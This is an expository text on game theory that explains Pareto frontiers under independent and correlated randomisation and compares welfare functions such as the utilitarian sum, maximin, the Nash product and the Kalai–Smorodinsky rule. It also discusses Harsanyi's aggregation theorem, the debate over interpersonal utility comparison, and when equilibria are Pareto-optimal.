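All the solutions in the garden game are Pareto-optimal because both utilities are concave, which means their graphs never curve upwards. A weighted sum of concave functions has its global maximum wherever its gradient is zero, so no other profile can make everyone better off. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule, restated here for maximisation. If all utilities are concave, the condition guarantees weak Pareto optimality, and if all are strictly concave, it guarantees Pareto optimality. When utilities are concave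 but not strictly so, strictly positive weights also guarantee Pareto optimality, as in the garden game.

Without concavity, the condition yields only candidates for Pareto optimality. In the battle of the sexes, with p and q as the probabilities of choosing film A, the gradients are (3q − 1, 3p − 1) and (3q − 2, 3p − 2). They point in opposite directions, or one of them is zero, only when p = q and both lie between 1/3 and 2/3. This is stricter than Carfì's J = 0, which holds for every p = q, including profiles where the gradients point the same way. The candidates' payoffs form the middle of the parabola, from (2/3, 1) to (1, 2/3). None of the candidates is Pareto-optimal. At p = q = 1/2, for instance, each player expects 0.75, and no small change raises both utilities, but both players would do better if they both chose film A.

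The condition also changes when a player's choice is at the limit of its range. The weighted sum must not increase as the player moves back into the range, but its derivative need not be zero. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the gradients with respect to the two probabilities of cooperating are (−2, 3) and (3, −2). With equal weights they add up to (1, 1), which points towards probabilities above 1, so the condition holds. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) uses such conditions, called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, for mixed strategies in finite games.

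### Independent mixing in two-player games

Expected utilities under independent mixing contain products of the players' probabilities and are generally not concave. Comparing a profile only with pure profiles also isn't enough to show that it is Pareto optimal. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017), in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, describe a game with three actions per player and a pure equilibrium that gives both players 1. No pure profile gives both more than 1, but both get a higher expected utility if each independently plays one of their first two actions with equal probability.

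Gatti and Sandholm (2014), in *Finding the Pareto Curve in Bimatrix Games is Easy*, show how to find the frontier exactly. They start with games in which each player has two actions. They fix player 1's expected utility, find the highest expected utility player 2 can then have, and repeat this for every possible value of player 1's utility. Their worked example is the following game.

| | Left | Right |
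|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 4 | 2.2, 2.6 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1.3 | 4, 1 |

Let x be the probability of Top and y the probability of Left. The expected utilities are

u₁ = 4 − 1.8x − y + 0.8xy and u₂ = 1 + 1.6x + 0.3y + 1.1xy.

Suppose player 1 is to get exactly 3. Solving the first equation for y gives y = (1 − 1.8x)/(1 − 0.8x), which is a valid probability when x is between 0 and 5/9. Each such x gives a different utility for player 2:

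| x | y | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.300 |
| 0.300 | 0.605 | 1.861 |
| 0.449 | 0.300 | 1.956 |
| 0.556 | 0 | 1.889 |

The maximum is about 1.956, at x = 0.449, which one can locate by setting the derivative of u₂ to zero. For other values of u₁ the maximum may lie at an end of the permitted range, where at least one player uses a pure action. The corresponding piece of the frontier is then a straight segment. When the maximum lies inside the range, both players mix and the piece is part of a parabola. Here the complete frontier has three pieces:

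| u₁ | Highest u₂ | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.264 | 9.4 − 2.7u₁ | player 2 plays Left, player 1 mixes |
| 2.264 to 3.415 | 4.3625 + 1.375u₁ − 2.921√(4u₁ − 7) | both mix |
| 3.415 to 4 | 4.556 − 0.889u₁ | player 2 plays Right, player 1 mixes |

The paper later prints the 2.6 in this game as 2.8, and it puts the joins between the pieces at 2.2 and 3. With 2.6, the three formulas are right, but the joins are at about 2.264 and 3.415. The curve meets both segments smoothly at those points, whereas the printed joins would leave small jumps.

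The highest u₂ falls throughout as u₁ rises, so no point of this curve dominates another. In some games it rises over part of the range, and one has to remove the dominated stretches, as the sweep does for a finite list. Mixing can also shrink the set of Pareto-optimal pure profiles. In this example, all four are Pareto-optimal if only pure profiles count, but only (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) remain so with independent mixing. For example, mixing can raise player 2's payoff from the 1.3 of (Bottom, Left) to 1.956 while player 1 still gets 3.

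Gatti and Sandholm then sort all games in which each player has two actions into 19 cases, up to relabelling and changes of scale. They omit the proof, which they call straightforward but long. The frontier has at most four pieces, counting isolated points.

| Pure profiles on the frontier | Cases | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a single point |
| 2 | 8 | four unbroken shapes, made of a segment, a curve or both; four broken ones with one or two isolated points |
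| 3 | 7 | five unbroken shapes with two or three segments, two of which also have a curve; two broken ones |
| 4 | 3 | three or four segments in an unbroken line, or three segments with a gap |

The stag hunt's Pareto frontier is a single point. The prisoner's dilemma has three pure profiles on its frontier, joined by two segments that meet at (3, 3).

### The battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes the frontier depends heavily on how the couple can randomise. As before, let a and b be the probabilities that both choose film A and that both choose film B, so that the utilities are 2a + b and a + 2b. Independent mixing requires √a + √b ≤ 1. Squaring gives

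a + b + 2√(ab) ≤ 1.

Suppose film A is at least as likely as film B, so that a ≥ b. Then √(ab) is at least b, and the inequality implies a + 3b ≤ 1. Player 2's utility, a + 2b, is therefore at most 1, and player 1's utility is at most 2. So (2, 1) dominates every such profile except the one with a = 1, which gives (2, 1) itself. By symmetry, (1, 2) dominates all the other profiles for which b ≥ a. The frontier under independent mixing therefore consists of two points, (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are the tips of the boomerang.

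With a shared coin, the only constraint is a + b ≤ 1. The utilities add up to 3(a + b), which is at most 3. Every point on the segment from (2, 1) to (1, 2) reaches that maximum, so the whole segment is Pareto-optimal.

Whether the frontier consists of only two isolated points depends on how strongly the players prefer their own films. Suppose each values the preferred film at 4 instead of 2, and still values the other at 1. If they choose by tossing separate fair coins, each expects 1.25. Neither pure equilibrium dominates this outcome, because each gives one player only 1. The frontier now consists of the points (4, 1) and (1, 4) and a curve between (1, 1.6) and (1.6, 1), excluding the curve's endpoints. Such a curve appears whenever the preferred film is worth more than three times as much as the other.

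On this curve the couple often miss each other. With two fair coins they do so half the time and get (0, 0). Both film outings dominate this outcome, yet the mixed profile is Pareto-optimal. This cannot happen with correlated strategies, because a Pareto-optimal correlated strategy has only Pareto-optimal profiles in its support. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* shows that dominated outcomes can have positive probability even at a strong Nash equilibrium, where no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together.

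### Larger two-player games

For games with more actions, Gatti and Sandholm rely on the fact, also used in the drawing method, that two actions per player are enough to reach any boundary point of the region, and so any point of the frontier. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) proves a similar result using two linear programmes, which replace each player's strategy in turn with one that uses at most two actions and leaves neither player worse off.

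The frontier of a large game can be found by combining the frontiers of all its 2×2 sub-games and removing the dominated points. If each player has m actions, there are (m(m − 1)/2)² such sub-games, or 2,025 for m = 10.

Gatti and Sandholm bound the number of pieces by counting where these frontiers can cross. Two frontiers, each with up to four pieces, divide the range of u₁ into at most eight intervals. Within an interval, two quadratic pieces cross at most twice, so they split it into at most three parts, for at most 24 in all. Comparing one sub-game with fewer than m⁴ others cuts its frontier into at most 24m⁴ pieces. There are fewer than m⁴ sub-games, so the whole frontier has at most 24m⁸ pieces.

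Finding each crossing only requires solving an equation by formula, so the total running time is polynomial in m, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of m. The bound on the number of pieces is very loose, since for m = 2 it allows 6,144 pieces and the true maximum is four. Gatti and Sandholm left open whether a much smaller bound holds.

### Three or more players

They also left open whether the frontier remains easy to compute with more than two players. The linear programme and the first-order condition work for any number of players, but independent mixing becomes harder. The frontier is generally a surface or higher-dimensional object, and two actions per player may no longer suffice.

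Gatti and colleagues proved that one can still check whether a single profile is Pareto optimal in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and the utilities and probabilities are rational numbers. They add an imaginary player who has one action for each real player. The imaginary player's payoff from action i is the amount that player i would lose by moving from the given profile to a new one. The real players choose the new profile to make the imaginary player's best payoff as small as possible. If they can make it negative, every real player gains from the move. To detect moves that help some players and leave others indifferent, the method repeats a similar calculation for each player.

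The real players never need more than n actions each in this auxiliary game, so the algorithm can go through every combination of n-action sets, one set per player. For each combination, it decides whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution. With three players and ten actions each, there are 120³, or about 1.7 million, systems, each with nine unknown probabilities. The running time is polynomial in the number of actions, but the exponent grows roughly with the square of the number of players.

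With two players, it is safe to search only profiles with rational probabilities. Tu and Juang prove that such a profile is Pareto-optimal if no other profile with rational probabilities dominates it. They also show that this can fail with three players. In their counterexample, the equilibrium gives utilities (0, 0, −1), and a correlated strategy dominates it only if one pair of actions by players 1 and 2 is exactly √2 times as likely as another. Two rational probabilities cannot have that ratio, so the restricted search would wrongly accept the equilibrium as Pareto-optimal.

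Irrational numbers also affect the search for a profile that is both Pareto-optimal and an equilibrium. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) proves that with three or more players, deciding whether such a profile exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. It also corrects Gatti and colleagues, who had concluded from their fast check that the search for a strong Nash equilibrium belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be verified quickly. But a strong equilibrium may have only irrational probabilities, or fractions too long to write down in a reasonable time, which leaves no written solution for the fast check to verify. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists as an open question whether the hardness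 result for Pareto-optimal equilibria still holds when every utility is 0 or 1.

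## Choosing a welfare function and maximising it

A Pareto frontier often contains many points, and choosing among them with a welfare function means deciding how to trade one player's utility against another's. On a graph, each level curve of the function joins points with equal welfare. Maximising welfare means finding the highest level curve that meets the attainable region.

### The sum of utilities

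The level curves of the sum are straight lines with slope −1, because the sum stays the same when player 1 gains one unit and player 2 loses one. The sum increases as such a line moves up and to the right, so the maximum is where the line last touches the region. In the prisoner's dilemma, this last line is u₁ + u₂ = 6, which touches the region only at (3, 3). In the battle of the sexes with a shared coin, the last line touches the region along the whole side from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so maximising the sum does not single out one point on that side.

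A profile that maximises the sum of the players' utilities is always Pareto-optimal, because any profile that dominated it would have a larger sum.

Randomising cannot raise the maximum sum of utilities, because the expected sum is an average of the sums in the cells of the table. Tu and Juang showed this using supporting lines. One can therefore find a social optimum by adding the utilities in each cell and choosing the cell with the largest total, which is Pareto-optimal no matter how the players can randomise.

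### Weighted sums

An observer who cares more about one player can instead maximise w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, with positive weights w₁ and w₂. The level curves are lines with slope −w₁/w₂. Some pure profile still reaches the maximum. Every maximiser is still Pareto-optimal, because multiplying the differences in the proof by positive weights doesn't change their signs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two upper sides of the region have slopes −2/3 and −3/2. The sliding line therefore stops at (C, C) if w₁/w₂ is between 2/3 and 3/2, at (D, C) if the ratio is above 3/2, and at (C, D) if it is below 2/3. At exactly 3/2, the line contains the whole side from (3, 3) to (5, 0).

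Maximising a weighted sum can select dominated points if some weights are zero. In Tu and Juang's game with two rows and three columns, an observer who gives player 1 no weight is indifferent between (0, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2), although (3, 2) dominates the other two. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, avoid this by maximising in rounds. The observer first finds all the points that maximise player 2's utility, then maximises a sum with positive weights among those points, which leaves (3, 2). They prove that a point in a closed convex region is Pareto-optimal if and only if it remains after some sequence of such rounds. The weights must be non-negative in every round and all positive in the last, and the number of rounds need not exceed the number of players.

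### Which Pareto-optimal points a weighted sum can find

In a convex region, every Pareto-optimal point v maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The points that are strictly better than v for both players form a quadrant, and none of them is attainable. The region and the quadrant are therefore convex sets that don't overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line must pass through v, because v belongs to the region and is also the corner of the quadrant.

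We can write this line as w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = c, with the quadrant on the side where the weighted sum is at least c. Neither weight can be negative. If w₁ were negative, moving far enough to the right inside the quadrant would push the weighted sum below c. Every attainable point is on the other side, where the weighted sum is at most c, so v maximises this sum.

Sometimes one weight must be zero. For instance, the only supporting line at the highest point of a disc is horizontal, which gives player 1 no weight. In the correlated region of a finite game, positive weights are always enough, by the linear-programming argument in the previous section.

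The proof breaks down in the independent region, which need not be convex. The game with a spike at (4, 4) is an example:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 8 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8). If the players randomise separately, √a + √b + √c ≤ 1, by the same inequality between means as in the battle of the sexes. Suppose b is at least as large as c. Then c ≤ √(bc), and player 2's expected utility satisfies

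4a + 2b + 8c ≤ 4a + 2b + 2c + 6√(bc) ≤ 4(√a + √b + √c)² ≤ 4.

These inequalities can all be equalities only if a = 1 and b = c = 0, so player 2 gets less than 4 at every other profile of this kind. If c is larger than b, player 1 gets less than 4 by the same argument. Therefore no independent mixture can dominate (4, 4), so (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal.

Yet no weighted sum is maximised at (4, 4). If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, with w for player 1, the weighted sum is 4 at (4, 4), 2 + 6w at (8, 2) and 8 − 6w at (2, 8). The last two average 5 whatever w is, so one of them is always at least 5.

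Researchers in optimisation call a Pareto-optimal point supported if it maximises a weighted sum and unsupported if it doesn't. Unsupported points can make up nearly the whole frontier. In a two-by-two game that Gatti and Sandholm work through, the frontier under independent mixing is a continuous curve from (2, 4) to (4, 1) that lies below the straight line between those points. For instance, the curve passes through (3, 1.956), while the line passes through (3, 2.5). Maximising a weighted sum would therefore find only the two endpoints, whatever positive weights were used.

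### Maximin, the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Other welfare functions have bent or curved level curves and can select points that weighted sums miss. The maximin rule maximises the utility of the worst-off player. Its level curves are L-shaped, with corners on the line where both utilities are equal. In the game above, it selects (4, 4) under independent mixing, since every other profile gives at least one player less than 4.

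The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over a baseline, a utility profile representing either no agreement or the worst possible outcome. Its level curves are hyperbolas. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule finds the largest gain over the baseline that each player could get, then selects the best attainable point at which all players receive the same fraction of their largest gains.

We can compare the rules using the battle of the sexes, with player 1's utility from watching film A together raised from 2 to 4. The payoffs are now (4, 1) if the couple watch film A together, (1, 2) if they watch film B together and (0, 0) if they choose different films. With a shared random device, the frontier is the segment from (4, 1) to (1, 2), where u₁ + 3u₂ = 7. The baseline is (0, 0).

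| Rule | Selected utilities | Chance of film A | Needs a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4, 1 | 1 | no |
| Nash product | 3.5, 1.17 | 5/6 | yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.8, 1.4 | 3/5 | yes |
| Maximin | 1.75, 1.75 | 1/4 | no |

Maximising the sum of utilities favours player 1, who gets more utility from her favourite film. Maximin equalises the two utilities regardless of this difference. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player 70% of their maximum possible utility, which is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

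All the rules except the sum need randomisation here. Without a shared randomising device, only the two pure equilibria remain on the frontier. The Nash product selects (4, 1), and maximin ranks the two films equally, since each leaves one player with 1. No point on the frontier satisfies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because neither equilibrium gives both players the same fraction of their maximum. The best independent mixture that does gives about (1.41, 0.71), which (4, 1) dominates.

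Maximin can also rank a Pareto-optimal point equal to a point which that optimum dominates. In the game with two rows and three columns, the worst-off player gets 2 at both (2, 2) and (3, 2). A common remedy is to compare the payoffs of the next-worst-off player.

The outcome also depends on the baseline. Instead of (0, 0), one could use what each player can guarantee alone by randomising, which is 0.8 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. The Nash product then selects about (2.9, 1.37) instead of (3.5, 1.17), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects about (2.67, 1.44). Player 2 gets more under both rules because the new baseline is closer to the best payoff he can hope for.

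Maximising any of these functions is easy if the game is small enough to write out as a table, but some games are too large for that. In *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026) study people who have to share out offices and care only about how many neighbouring offices are occupied. With 20 people and 20 offices, there are more than two quintillion allocations. They prove that maximising the sum, the minimum or the product of utilities is NP-complete in these games, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a given allocation is Pareto-optimal is comparably hard.

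### How the result depends on the units

Tripling all of player 1's utilities in the prisoner's dilemma changes nothing about how she plays, but it changes the sums:

| Profile | Original utilities | Sum | After tripling | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 3, 3 | 6 | 9, 3 | 12 |
| (C, D) | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| (D, C) | 5, 0 | 5 | 15, 0 | 15 |
| (D, D) | 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 1 | 4 |

The social optimum moves from (C, C) to (D, C), but the Pareto-optimal profiles are the same three as before. Tripling her utilities has the same effect as tripling her weight in the sum, so an observer who can choose the units can make any of the three the social optimum.

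Tripling player 1's utilities has the opposite effect under maximin, which selects (3, 3) in the original game and about (4.09, 4.09) after the tripling. The second outcome gives player 1 only about 1.36 in her old units. Adding a constant to one player's utilities can also change maximin's choice. If player 1's utilities in the film example all rise by 1, maximin selects film B for certain, while the sum still selects film A. The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select (C, C) before and after the tripling, provided the baseline is rescaled too.

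Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes which comparisons of utility each rule requires. To maximise a sum of utilities, an observer must be able to compare gains and losses between people, but the zero points of their utility scales don't matter. To apply maximin, the observer must be able to compare levels of utility to tell who is worse off.

Relative utilitarianism fixes the units by rescaling each player's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and then adding them. This makes the result independent of the original units, but dependent on which outcomes the game contains. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma has a third action that gives her 0 and player 2 −20, whatever player 2 does. She has no reason to use it, because defecting always gives her more. Without this action, the rescaled sum is 1.2 at (C, C) and 1 at (D, C). With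 it, player 2's scale runs from −20 to 5, the sums become 1.52 and 1.8, and the optimum moves to (D, C). The same happens with the Nash product if the baseline is each player's worst outcome.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who ranks lotteries over social outcomes. In the version that Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out, the theorem has three premises:

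1. Each individual's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The observer's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the observer. If in addition some individual ranks it strictly higher, so does the observer.

It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, with positive weights. The 1955 paper used a weaker third premise, which only required the observer to be indifferent when all the individuals were, so it allows zero or negative weights.

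Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that relies on coin tosses. Put each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and let W(x, y) be the observer's utility when the first person gets x and the second gets y, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two fair coin tosses. The first leads to (x, y) or (0, 0), and the second to (x, 0) or (0, y). Each person has the same chances in both, so the observer must be indifferent between them, which gives

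W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).

The first person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. If the second person gets 0 either way, the observer must be indifferent too, so W(x, 0) = x·W(1, 0). Similarly, W(0, y) = y·W(0, 1). The observer's utility is therefore a weighted sum of x and y, with weights W(1, 0) and W(0, 1).

This proof assumes that any result for one person can be combined with any result for the other. Games rarely allow that. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no profile gives both players 5. Other proofs don't need the assumption. In a correlated region, the third premise makes the observer's utility depend only on the utility profile, and the second makes the observer's utility for a mixture of profiles the weighted average of the utilities for each. The level curves of the observer's utility must therefore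 be parallel straight lines.

An observer who uses maximin must therefore reject one of the premises. Consider a coin toss between (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the battle of the sexes. If the observer applies maximin to expected utilities, the toss is worth 1.5 and each result is worth only 1. That violates expected utility theory, in which a gamble is never better than all of its results. If the observer applies maximin only to the final results, the toss is worth 1, and a certain (1.2, 1.2) would be better. But both players prefer the toss, so this ranking violates the third premise.

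Critics have defended both ways out. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss can be better than either result because it gives both people a fair chance, so an observer need not obey expected utility theory. Greaves notes that others reject the third premise because they value equality in how people's lives actually turn out. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that an approximate version of this premise still leads to approximately a weighted sum, though a stronger condition is needed to keep every weight positive.

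In the game with payoffs (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8), both players would prefer a fair coin toss between the last two, which gives each an expected payoff of 5, to a certain (4, 4). The premises then require the observer to prefer the toss too, and so to rank at least one of (8, 2) and (2, 8) above (4, 4). This holds even if the players have no shared coin and the unequal result would be final. Anyone who would still choose (4, 4) has a reason to doubt the premises.

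The theorem also does not determine the weights. Every Pareto-optimal profile in a correlated region maximises some weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, so in a single game Harsanyi's premises rule out no profile that the Pareto criterion allows. They do require the observer to use the same weights for every choice, but finding the right weights requires a way to compare different people's utilities.

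### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

Lionel Robbins influentially argued in 1932 that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis, because people can observe their own satisfaction directly but have only indirect evidence of anyone else's. Ruling out these comparisons limits how individual preferences can be combined, though. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a social ranking can satisfy three conditions at once: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two alternatives without regard to the others, and it has no dictator. Amartya Sen later showed that acceptable rules become possible once some comparisons between people are allowed.

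Harsanyi replied to Robbins that people compare the utilities of others all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He proposed that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on the psychological traits that shape their tastes, and that the laws connecting these are the same for everyone. We know little about those laws, so we often make mistakes, but this doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. He admitted that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of a very obscure kind of art enjoy it as much as they claim.

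Harsanyi also argued that an observer who satisfies the premises must act as if comparing utilities, whatever the evidence. This is true, but it doesn't help the observer choose the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how a principle of impartiality could determine them. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, so everyone's utility must be measured on the same scale and counted equally. To apply the principle, however, the observer must already know when two people are equally well off.

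Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to find a common unit of utility using only people's preferences. They look for a repeatable change in the social outcome that each person values by the same amount each time. For lotteries, one such change moves a fixed amount of probability from one set of outcomes to another that everyone prefers. Scaling each person's utility so that this change is worth one unit gives a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and the change moves probability from the worst to the best, the result is relative utilitarianism.

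A different unit leads to the Nash product. With this unit, the change multiplies the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same factor. The matching utilities are the logarithms of people's gains over the worst outcome, and adding these logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the gains. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are these two kinds and their combinations.

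In the prisoner's dilemma, a natural unit is a shift of probability from (D, D) to (C, C). Both players gain 2 from a complete shift, so they get equal weights and the weighted sum is highest at (C, C). If player 1's utilities are tripled, her gain triples too, so dividing her utilities by that gain cancels the change. But other units are just as valid. Shifting probability from (D, D) to an even mixture of (C, C) and (D, C) also benefits both players, by 3 and 0.5. Dividing by these gains makes player 2's weight six times player 1's, and the weighted sum is then highest at (C, D). Caradonna and Raines's approach therefore removes the dependence on arbitrary utility scales, but still requires a judgement about how much each player's gains should count. They accept that choosing between units takes further economic or moral considerations.

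### Sen's criticism

Sen raised a separate objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people rank gambles, but utilitarians want to add up well-being. The theorem does not show that these utilities and well-being are measured on the same scale, even for one person.

Suppose each person's utility for gambles is the square root of their well-being. Then giving two people 5 units of well-being each yields a total utility of about 4.47, while giving one 10 and the other nothing yields about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the equal division ranks higher under the theorem. An observer who follows the theorem therefore gives priority to the worse off and is not a utilitarian in the usual sense.

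Harsanyi answered that this was a quarrel about words. If Sen accepted the premises, he would have to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities anyway, and refusing to call them welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". The square-root example supports this reply. Suppose the choice is between a certain 4 units of well-being for each of two people and a fair coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. The toss gives the higher total well-being, 10 rather than 8. But each person's expected utility is 2 from the certain outcome and about 1.58 from the toss, so both prefer the certain outcome. Maximising the sum of well-being therefore means choosing the toss against both people's preferences.

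This doesn't rescue Harsanyi's claim to have justified utilitarianism. If well-being has a scale of its own and people are rightly cautious about risking it, the premises count against adding it up. The philosopher John Broome suggested avoiding this problem by defining one difference in well-being as twice another when it counts for twice as much in gambles. Greaves argues that early utilitarians never settled what such ratios meant, so Harsanyi was free to supply a meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to calling one box "twice the size" of another, which could refer to its height or its volume. They also list other ways to measure well-being, such as asking how many years in one state of health are worth one year in a better one. These methods may not agree with each other or with people's choices between gambles, so Greaves's defence works only if none of them captures what "well-being"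 already meant.

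## Checking whether a Pareto-optimal profile is an equilibrium

To see whether a profile is Pareto-optimal, one only needs the attainable region. To see whether it is an equilibrium, one also has to know which points a single player can reach from it. With two players the check takes three steps:

1. Mark the utility profile that the strategies give.
2. Mark the points that player 1 can reach by changing only her own strategy. If any of them lies further to the right, the profile is not an equilibrium.
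3. Mark the points that player 2 can reach alone. If any of them lies higher, the profile is not an equilibrium.

A profile that passes both steps is an equilibrium. It is enough to mark the deviations to pure strategies. For the prisoner's dilemma the check gives:

| Profile | Point | Player 1 alone can reach | Player 2 alone can reach | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | (3, 3) | (5, 0), further right | (0, 5), higher | no |
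| (C, D) | (0, 5) | (1, 1), further right | (3, 3), lower | no |
| (D, C) | (5, 0) | (3, 3), further left | (1, 1), higher | no |
| (D, D) | (1, 1) | (0, 5), further left | (5, 0), lower | yes |

None of the three Pareto-optimal pure profiles is an equilibrium; the only pure equilibrium is the dominated profile. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* notes that the Pareto-optimal mixed profiles are those in which at least one player cooperates for certain. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the certain cooperator gains 1 + q by defecting instead, so none of these profiles is an equilibrium either.

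The drawing has to show strategies as well as utilities, because several profiles can give the same point. In the stag hunt, the hunters get (7, 7) if both go for hares, and also if each independently goes for the stag with probability 3/4. The first profile is an equilibrium, but the second is not, because a hunter who switches to always going for hares gets 7.75.

### Utility that a player cannot influence

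The equilibrium test depends only on whether a player can raise their own payoff by deviating alone, regardless of how much the deviation changes the other player's payoff. Changing a part of a player's utility that depends only on the others' actions can therefore move the Pareto frontier without changing any equilibrium.

Subtracting 3 from each player's utility whenever the other cooperates was enough to make mutual defection Pareto-optimal in the prisoner's dilemma. If we subtract 5 instead, the game becomes:

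| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the original game, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's utility by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. But (D, D) now Pareto-dominates every other profile, so it is the only Pareto-optimal one. Cooperating raised the other player's utility by 3 or 4 in the original game but now lowers it by 1 or 2, so there is no longer a dilemma.

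*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) turns this observation into a general theorem. Every finite game splits in exactly one way into three games whose utilities add up to the original ones. The nonstrategic component contains the part of each player's utility that the player cannot influence, which equals the player's utility averaged over their own actions with the others' actions held fixed. The other two are a potential component, in which a single function describes everyone's incentives, and a harmonic component, in which incentives form cycles, as in matching pennies.

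In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's nonstrategic utility is 4 if player 2 cooperates (the average of 3 and 5) and 0.5 if player 2 defects. Subtracting each player's nonstrategic utility leaves payoffs of (−1, −1) at (C, C), (−0.5, 1) at (C, D), (1, −0.5) at (D, C) and (0.5, 0.5) at (D, D). With these payoffs, mutual defection is Pareto-optimal and has the largest total payoff.

Candogan and colleagues prove that by changing only the nonstrategic component, one can make the pure equilibria coincide with the Pareto-optimal pure profiles. Their construction has two steps:

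1. For each player, look at every combination of the others' actions that occurs in some pure equilibrium. Shift the player's utilities for that combination so that the equilibrium gives 0. The player's other actions then give 0 or less, because the equilibrium action was a best reply.
2. For every other combination of the others' actions, subtract enough to make all the player's utilities negative.

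All the equilibria now give everyone 0. At any other profile, nobody gets more than 0 and at least one player gets less, so every equilibrium dominates it. In the battle of the sexes, the first step is enough. The payoffs become 0, 0 when the couple see either film together, and −1, −1 or −2, −2 when they go to different films. The new payoffs no longer reflect their disagreement about which film to see, although neither of them has any new reason to choose one film over the other.

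The paper states the theorem for every finite game, but the theorem requires at least one pure equilibrium. Matching pennies has none, although every finite game has a Pareto-optimal pure profile. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (Feinstein and Rudloff, 2021) helps explain this difference. It shows that equilibria are the Pareto-optimal points of another problem, whose ordering compares two profiles only if they differ in one player's strategy, and then only by that player's utility. This ordering is not transitive. In matching pennies, the players take turns improving their own utility and return to the starting profile after four moves. Pareto dominance is transitive, so in a finite game a chain of Pareto improvements must end.

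Changing the nonstrategic component can also make an efficient equilibrium inefficient. If a second profile differs from a pure equilibrium in at least two players' actions, every player faces different actions from the others in the two profiles. This lets us add a constant to each player's utility whenever the others play as they do in the second profile, without changing anyone's incentives or their utility at the equilibrium. If the constant is large enough, the second profile dominates the equilibrium. The players' best responses therefore determine every equilibrium of the game, but not whether a given pure equilibrium is efficient.

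### Why equilibria in the interior are usually inefficient

In the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, each player chooses their preferred film with probability 2/3 and has an expected utility of 2/3. In the drawing, player 1 can move the point along a vertical segment, from (2/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 4/3), and player 2 can move it along a horizontal one, from (1/3, 2/3) to (4/3, 2/3). Neither can gain by deviating alone, but player 1 could double player 2's expected utility without reducing her own.

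In any two-player game with finitely many actions, an equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal if one player mixes between actions and the other player prefers one of them. The mixing player is indifferent between those actions, so switching to the preferred one helps the other player without lowering the mixing player's payoff. The stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 7/8 and has an expected payoff of 7.875, is not Pareto-optimal for this reason. With three or more players, this argument can fail because a switch that helps one of the others may harm another.

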